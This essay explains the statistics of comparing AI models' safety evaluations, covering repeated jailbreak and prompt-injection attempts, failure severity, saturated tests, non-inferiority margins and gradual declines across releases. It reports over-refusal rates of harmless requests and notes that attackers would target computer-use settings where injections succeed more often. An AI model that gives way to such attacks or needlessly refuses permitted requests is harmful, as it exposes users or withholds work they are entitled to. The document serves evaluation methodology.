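If an attacker has 100 tries, lowering the failure rate from 0.010 to 0.009 makes little difference to the chance of success, but lowering it from 0.002 to 0.001 nearly halves that chance. The average number of tries until the first success is 1 divided by the failure rate, so it rises from 100 to 111 in the first case and from 500 to 1,000 in the second. The relative change in the failure rate therefore determines how much the attacker's work increases. Whether the extra work deters the attacker depends on how much effort each try takes. A person typing messages by hand may give up after fifty, but software can easily make a thousand attempts unless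 the developer limits or suspends the account.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a model fails half the time on 2 of 1,000 requests and never on the others, so its average failure rate is 0.001. Someone who picks one of these requests at random and repeats it 100 times has a 0.2% chance of success, instead of the roughly 10% expected if attempts were independent, because the model will almost certainly always refuse that request. Someone who tries 100 different requests still has a chance of about 10%. Attackers also learn from refusals, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. The average failure rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how likely repeated attempts are to succeed.

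Some developers therefore test repeated attempts directly. In OpenAI's jailbreak test for Astra, automated attackers read the model's answers and adjust their strategy over several messages. OpenAI reports the results by attacker budget, the number of attacks allowed. With a budget of n, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attacks.

Anthropic reports prompt injection results in a similar way. On a benchmark developed by the security company Gray Swan with the British and American government AI institutes, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 83.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rates per attempt would be about 11% and 0.5%. Lowering each of those rates by 0.001 would reduce 83.2% to 82.9% and 7.1% to 5.7%, a drop several times larger for Haiku 5.5.

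The attempts were not equally likely to succeed, though. Against Haiku 5.5, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 0.2% of coding cases but in 24.4% of cases where the model operated a computer through its screen. An attacker who knows this will target computer use, so improving the average by 0.001 through better coding results would do little to stop them.

### How harmful the failures are

A safe-response rate counts every violation equally, whether the model used a forbidden word or gave a working recipe for a poison. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, also measured how harmful the unsafe answers were. They had a reasoning model grade the harm of each one as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on its potential severity and likelihood. The grader didn't see OpenAI's policy, so it judged how dangerous an answer was rather than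 how clearly it broke a rule.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older model o3. Such a difference in severity can easily outweigh a small difference in the score. Suppose a model with o3's share gives 9 unsafe answers in 1,000 and a model with GPT-5 Thinking's share gives 10. The first would score 0.001 higher but give about 3.8 moderately or highly harmful answers, compared with about 1.5 for the second.

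The way OpenAI trained GPT-5 may explain the difference. During reinforcement learning, each answer was scored from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward was the product of the two scores. A severe violation scored 0 for safety and so received no reward, while a borderline one could still receive part of it. Training therefore discouraged serious failures more strongly than minor ones, but a refusal evaluation counts each as one failure.

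GPT-5 Thinking and o3 differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Unsafe answers were again less harmful when they came from the model trained to give safe completions than from the one trained to refuse. On malicious requests, however, the safe-completion model failed slightly more often. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. A developer who looked only at the safe-response rate would have seen a small regression.

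Human reviewers saw a similar pattern in answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They judged 85% of o3's answers safe and 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's, so the unsafe share fell by a third. The share they considered clearly unsafe, rather than borderline, fell by half. These reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy either, which makes the result more convincing than the automatic grades alone. However, OpenAI organized the study and tested its own models.

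Not every evaluation separates failures by severity. Anthropic notes that its grading of multi-turn conversations for Opus 4.5 did not. OpenAI did report severity for a test of coding agents, on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, but nearly all of the misbehavior was minor. The rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4. The increase was therefore probably not dangerous, which a reader could not tell from the total rate alone.

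### Failures that other safeguards catch

Most developers combine the model with other safeguards, which may include classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers, standing instructions, or account suspensions. OpenAI's traffic estimates leave out these safeguards, so the company expects users to see fewer violations than the estimates suggest.

How much a gain of 0.001 in a model's score matters to users depends on whether other safeguards already catch the failures it fixes. If a model has ten failures per 1,000 unsafe prompts and a filter blocks nine of them, fixing any one of the ten raises the model's score by 0.001. Users see a difference only if the training fixes the failure that the filter misses, in which case none of the failures reach them. A developer can check this by running the whole system, including the filter, on the prompts whose answers changed.

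Even a much larger difference between models can disappear when a product adds its own instructions. In a test of requests that could encourage disordered eating, Claude Opus 5.5 responded safely 95.64% of the time through Anthropic's API, compared with 96.89% for Opus 5. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds instructions, the gap shrank to within the margin of error. People who use claude.ai would probably not notice the 1.25-point decline, but it matters to people using apps built on the API without comparable instructions.

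Extra safeguards don't always help with the last few failures. Fable 5.1's rate of successful prompt injections was 0.07% both with and without Anthropic's additional protections. That is only two successes in 2,800 attempts, so the protections may well stop some attacks of this kind, but the result gives no reason to assume they would have stopped these.

### Saturated tests and large numbers of users

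OpenAI replaced its saturated standard set. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic concluded that both its harmful and its harmless single-turn requests were "nearing saturation", even after it had added five languages, and said it would concentrate on longer conversations and harder cases. On this view, effort spent raising a score from 0.998 to 0.999 is misplaced. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a perfect score on harmful election requests, but it refused only 84.3% of harmful requests as a coding agent and 82.6% of harmful tasks when it controlled a computer. Both rates fall short of a perfect score by more than a hundred times 0.001.

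A change of 0.001 can still matter at scale, even if Cohen's h is only 0.01. If a service answers 100 million prompts a day and one in 1,000 is unsafe, lowering the failure rate on unsafe prompts by 0.001 prevents 100 unsafe answers a day, or 36,500 a year. If 15% of those would have been moderately or highly harmful, as with GPT-5 Thinking's biology failures, the change prevents about 5,500 such answers a year. Similarly, an increase of 0.001 in the over-refusal rate would add almost 100,000 needless refusals a day.

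Both arguments can be right, because they concern different quantities. The scale argument is about the failure rate in real use, so it applies to a test score only if a gain of 0.001 on the test means an equal gain in real use. OpenAI's comparison with production data makes this doubtful even for much larger gains. Reducing real failures by a fraction of a percent can matter a great deal to users, but a saturated test is a poor way to detect such a reduction. A developer with many users has much more reason to measure failures in real traffic and on new, harder prompts than to track the third decimal of an old score.

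Sampling traffic can miss failures that are very rare and very harmful. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it, yet it would occur about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for this in the estimate. If all such failures occurred in 1% of the traffic, a million conversations drawn from that 1% would contain ten of them on average, and the developer would divide the measured rate by 100 to get the rate for all users. This requires the developer to know which 1% to sample. Old conversations may also lack examples of what users will try with a more capable model, so Williams and colleagues recommend keeping other tests designed to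 find rare, severe failures.

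## What "no significant difference" shows

If a difference is not statistically significant, the data are consistent with the two models being equally safe. They are usually also consistent with a range of real differences, which in a small test can include a serious loss of safety.

If an old model answers all five prompts in a test safely and a new model fails on all five, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 2 ÷ 2⁵ = 0.0625. The difference is not significant at the 5% level, even though one model scored 1 and the other 0. Larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose each model answers a separate set of 1,000 prompts, and the true failure rate has risen from 1% to 1.5%. Users would get 50% more unsafe answers, but a two-sided test would miss the change about 83% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore likely whether or not the new model is worse.

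The confidence interval for the difference is more informative than the verdict of "no significant difference". With 10 failures for the old model and 9 for the new one, the interval calculated earlier ran from −0.0075 to 0.0095. The new model scored better, but it could still be less safe by 0.0075.

### The extremism score of GPT-5.5

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI writes that the model performs on par with GPT-5.4 and that the regressions in most categories are not statistically significant. The largest regressions are in hate, where permitted translations explain the low score, and in extremism, where the score fell from 1.000 to 0.925. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts behind these scores, name the significance test or say which regressions were significant.

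We can still calculate how many prompts would make the fall in the extremism score significant. GPT-5.4 had no failures, so if both models answered the same prompts once each, their results differ only on the prompts GPT-5.5 failed. Because all m of these discordant prompts favor GPT-5.4, the exact p-value is 2 ÷ 2^m.

| Prompts | Failures that give 0.925 | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 0.25 |
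| 53 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 67 | 5 | 0.0625 |
| 80 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 200 | 15 | 0.00006 |

The fall in GPT-5.5's extremism score is statistically significant if the set had at least about 80 prompts, or about 120 with a Bonferroni correction for nine categories. In that case, "on par" is the wrong description of that row unless the grading was at fault. A test with fewer prompts would be too weak to show that the models are on par.

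A later document suggests that the set was small. OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 gives six models extremism scores of 0.906, 0.925 or 0.943. The smallest set that can produce all three values has 53 prompts, with 5, 4 and 3 failures. This is only an inference from rounded decimals, and OpenAI may have changed the prompts between April and August. But if GPT-5.5 answered 53 prompts in April, it failed on 4 of them, and its true failure rate on such prompts could be anywhere from 2% to 18%. Even if the old model never failed and the new one had a true failure rate of 7.5%, a test of this size would produce a significant result only about 20% of the time.

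Separate tests for each category can also miss a decline that occurs in all of them. If nine independent categories of equal size each decline by one standard error, each p-value is 0.32, and a developer could truthfully report that no regression was significant. The average decline, however, is three times its own standard error, with a p-value of 0.003. In the GPT-5.5 table, six of the nine scores fell and three rose compared with GPT-5.4. The unweighted average fell by 0.018, or by 0.011 without the hate row. Testing whether that average decline is due to chance would require the number of prompts and the paired results.

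### Parity claims in other system cards

In the August update, OpenAI counts two models as comparable if the difference between their scores is not statistically significant. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol matches the ChatGPT model it replaced in every category except gore and sexual content. Sol's score fell by 0.062 on gore and 0.056 on sexual content. It also fell by 0.037 on extremism, which OpenAI still counts as comparable. Under this definition, a developer can make more categories count as comparable by testing fewer prompts.

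For the image tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that performance generally improved on Sol and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant." It does not name the statistical test or give the number of images. Elsewhere in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for a set of known jailbreaks. With such intervals for the image scores, a reader could estimate how large the regression might be. For example, if two independent scores each have a margin of ±0.02, their difference has a margin of about ±0.028. Without intervals or an image count, a reader can't tell whether the hate regression reflects one unlucky answer out of many or a substantial decline on a few dozen images.

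For GPT-5.4, OpenAI named two categories with statistically significant improvements, but described minor regressions on erotic images as having "low statistical significance". That phrase could mean a p-value of 0.06 or 0.6.

Anthropic usually prints margins of error, so readers can check more of its claims. For example, the score on disordered eating fell from 96.89% for Claude Opus 5 to 95.64% for Opus 5.5 through the API, but the decline on claude.ai was within the margin of error. Anthropic's summary of the Opus 5.5 results gives neither the number of requests nor the size of the margin, but its earlier Opus 5 card gives a margin of ±0.56 points for the 96.89%. If that is a 95% half-width, it implies about 3,700 independent answers. With the same number of answers for Opus 5.5, the interval for the API decline would run from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, so the decline is probably real.

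The change on claude.ai, where Opus 5 scored 99.67% (±0.25%), is harder to determine. If Opus 5.5 scored 0.3 points lower, the difference would be within the margin of error, but the interval around it would include a decline of 0.7 points, enough to triple the failure rate from 0.33% to about 1%. The instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai clearly help both models, but a difference within the margin of error doesn't establish that the models are equally safe with those instructions.

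The margins in the Opus 5 card also show that results described as "comparable" can be consistent with a wide range of differences. In long conversations about child safety through the API, Opus 5 behaved appropriately 86% (±4%) of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 89% (±3%). Anthropic describes the two models' performance on child safety as comparable overall. If the two scores are independent, the interval for the change runs from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 2.

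### Testing whether a loss is small enough

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the models are equal and looks for evidence against it. A developer who wants to claim that a new model is no less safe needs to start from the opposite assumption, that the model is worse by an amount that matters. This is a non-inferiority test:

1. Choose the margin Δ before the test. It is the smallest increase in the failure rate that would change the decision to release the model.
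2. Calculate the observed increase d, which is the new model's failure rate minus the old one's, and its standard error.
3. Calculate the upper limit, d + 1.645 × standard error. If the true increase were Δ or more, this limit would fall below Δ at most 5% of the time.
4. If the limit is below Δ, the new model is non-inferior. Otherwise the question remains open, because failing this test doesn't prove that the new model is worse.

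Suppose each model answers 10,000 separate prompts, and the old one fails on 100 and the new one on 104. The increase is 0.0004, with a standard error of 0.0014 and an upper confidence limit of 0.0027. This shows that the new model is non-inferior with a margin of 0.005, but not with a margin of 0.002. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, which doesn't show whether the increase is within either margin.

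An equivalence test also checks the other side, so both ends of the interval d ± 1.645 × standard error must lie between −Δ and Δ. Donald Schuirmann described this procedure, called two one-sided tests, in 1987 for showing that two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream in similar amounts. It uses a 90% interval because each test has a 5% risk of error and the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once. Safety teams rarely need to show equivalence, since they don't mind if the new model is much safer, but this is the right test for a claim that two models are "on par".

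If the models are truly equally safe, each with a safe-response rate p, the number of prompts per model for 80% power is

n = 6.18 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ Δ²

where 6.18 is the square of 1.645 + 0.84. At a rate of 0.99, this gives:

| Margin | Largest failure rate the margin allows | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | just under 1.1% | 122,000 |
| 0.002 | just under 1.2% | 31,000 |
| 0.005 | just under 1.5% | 4,900 |
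| 0.010 | just under 2% | 1,200 |

Pairing helps as much here as in an ordinary comparison. If the models answer the same prompts and disagree on 0.5% of them, testing against a margin of 0.001 takes about 31,000 prompts instead of 122,000. The number of prompts needed also depends on the true difference between the models. With a margin of 0.001, a new model that is safer by 0.001 needs only about 29,000 separate prompts to pass. One that is worse by 0.0005 needs about 500,000, even though it should pass.

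The same formula gives the margin that a test of a given size can support. With 1,000 separate prompts per model, the margin is 0.011, which is larger than the old model's failure rate. A developer who reports no significant difference on such a test without choosing a margin has in effect accepted that failures may have more than doubled.

Poor measurement can help a model pass a non-inferiority test, a weakness that ordinary tests don't have. Suppose the failure rate has truly risen by 0.008, but the grader misses half of all unsafe answers from both models. The expected increase in the measured failure rate is then only 0.004, which is below a margin of 0.005. Easy prompts have a similar effect. On 300 harmful election requests sent through the API, Anthropic reports perfect scores for four of the five models in its table, so almost any two of them would look equivalent, whatever their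 differences on harder requests. One safeguard is to include a model known to be less safe. If the test doesn't distinguish that model from the others, passing it is weak evidence that a new model is as safe as the old one.

### Four possible results

A comparison can end in four ways, because a difference's detectability is separate from its importance. The results below are invented, use separate prompts for each model and assume a margin of 0.005. The last column uses 95% intervals, which make the test against the margin slightly stricter than 90% intervals would.

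| Result | Prompts per model | Failures, old and new | Increase in the failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable and important | 10,000 | 100 and 200 | 0.010 (0.007 to 0.013) |
| Detectable but trivial | 1,000,000 | 10,000 and 11,000 | 0.001 (0.0007 to 0.0013) |
| Undetected but possibly important | 1,000 | 10 and 15 | 0.005 (−0.005 to 0.015) |
| Shown to be trivial | 20,000 | 200 and 210 | 0.0005 (−0.0015 to 0.0025) |

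Neither the increase from 10 to 15 failures nor the increase from 200 to 210 is statistically significant, but the two results support different decisions. In the smaller test, with uniform priors, there is about an 84% probability that the new model is less safe and about an even chance that it is worse by more than the margin, so the developer should collect more data before release. With 200 and 210 failures, even the upper end of the interval is half the margin, so the developer can stop testing.

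The million-prompt result, by contrast, is statistically significant, with a p-value far below 0.001, but it is still well inside the margin. A developer who set the margin at 0.0005 would have to call the same increase important.

Some results fall between these groups. Opus 5.5's decline on disordered eating is probably real, but its interval runs from 0.4 to 2.1 points, so the decline could be smaller or larger than the one-point margin for importance. If the extremism set had 53 prompts, GPT-5.5's difference on it would not be statistically significant but could still be important.

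In Anthropic's comparison of Claude Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 on prompt injection, a non-significant difference does support a claim of similarity. Anthropic calls the models comparable because the difference between 2 and 5 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts could be noise. That alone wouldn't show similarity, but with so many attempts the confidence interval is narrow. If the attempts are independent, an interval based on Wilson limits rules out an increase of more than about 0.11 percentage points in Fable 5.1's rate. However, the attempts come from only 14 scenarios, so the uncertainty about new scenarios is considerably larger.

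### Who should set the margin

A developer knows its traffic and its other safeguards, so it is well placed to estimate the effect of a given increase in failures. But it also benefits from a wide margin, which makes a new model easier to release. Fixing the margin before anyone sees the scores would help guard against this. In drug trials, companies propose a non-inferiority margin, and regulators can object to it before the trial starts. An outside evaluator could review the margin for a language model in the same way, and publishing the margin with the reasons for it would let users object too.

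OpenAI has described something like a margin, though only in words. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI says it uses estimates from user traffic to check for "very significant increases" in bad behavior, where "significant" seems to mean large. It would have investigated further after a "more substantial deterioration" in the most safety-relevant categories. Without a number, an outsider can't tell how large an increase would have triggered that investigation, and OpenAI could have decided what was large enough after it saw the results.

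The margin should differ between categories, because an increase in failures that is tolerable for crude jokes may not be tolerable for instructions for making a nerve agent. It should also depend on the starting rate. A margin of 0.005 allows a failure rate of 1% to rise by half, to 1.5%, but allows a rate of 0.1% to rise sixfold, to 0.6%. For rare failures, it is therefore better to limit the ratio of the two rates.

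No finite test can reliably show that a model with the same failure rate as its predecessor is not worse by any amount, because the number of prompts required grows without limit as the margin shrinks. This is a problem for requests such as those about chemical weapons, where any increase in help might be considered unacceptable. If the acceptable increase is too small to test, the developer should say so and rely on other evidence, such as expert review of every failure and tests of the filters around the model. Widening the margin to suit the number of available prompts could let a model pass even if its failure rate had risen by more than the acceptable amount.

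### Slow declines over many releases

A more serious objection to margins is that they permit a slow decline. Suppose the margin allows each release to be up to 0.002 worse than the previous one, and each is 0.001 worse. With 250,000 prompts per model, each release has a better than 80% chance of passing, and passing is the correct result because the difference is within the margin. But after ten releases, a failure rate that started at 0.010 has doubled to 0.020. Medical researchers call this problem biocreep, in which each new drug is slightly worse than the one it was compared with.

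Comparing every new model with the same older one fixes this. In this example, the third release is 0.003 worse than that older model, so it would almost certainly fail with a margin of 0.002.

Anthropic's scores on disordered eating show why the reference model matters. Anthropic reports API scores of 97.70% for Opus 4.8, 96.89% for Opus 5 and 95.64% for Opus 5.5. Each drop is about one point, but the failure rate nearly doubled over the two releases, from 2.30% to 4.36%. Anthropic warns that routine updates to its evaluations change the scores of earlier models, but the score of Opus 5 is the same in both publications, so a change to the test between them is less likely.

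The decline may partly result from reducing needless refusals. Across all policy areas, the share of harmless requests that the model refused through the API fell from 0.35% for Opus 4.8 to 0.09% for Opus 5, while the safe-response rate fell from 97.46% to 96.34%. A developer can reasonably accept that tradeoff, but a comparison with a fixed model shows the total decline, so the developer can accept it knowingly instead of reaching it through small steps.

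Fixed comparisons can also be reassuring. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in six of nine categories, but it scored higher than GPT-5.1 in all nine except extremism and sexual content. OpenAI's table lists all four models side by side, so readers can see that the declines from GPT-5.4 are not part of a steady fall.

The result depends on which older model serves as the reference. In the August update, OpenAI gives these scores for sexual content involving minors:

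| Model | Safe-response rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.829 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.991 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.939 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.922 |

Sol scores 0.017 lower than the June update, which OpenAI uses as the reference. It scores 0.069 lower than the May update, with a failure rate more than eight times as high, but it scores higher than GPT-5.3 Instant. A developer that chooses the reference after seeing the scores can usually find one that makes the new model look good, so it should name both the reference and the margin in advance. Always using the best earlier score would be too strict, because the best of several scores is partly luck. Rerunning the chosen model on new prompts removes the effect of that luck.

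The developer will eventually have to replace the reference model, because its policy may change or the old model may become so much weaker than its successors that the comparison is too easy to pass. Any safety lost by then should still count against the total margin. If that margin is 0.002 and the new reference is 0.001 less safe than the old one, later models can lose only another 0.001. Otherwise, each replacement would restart the slow decline that the fixed comparison was meant to prevent.
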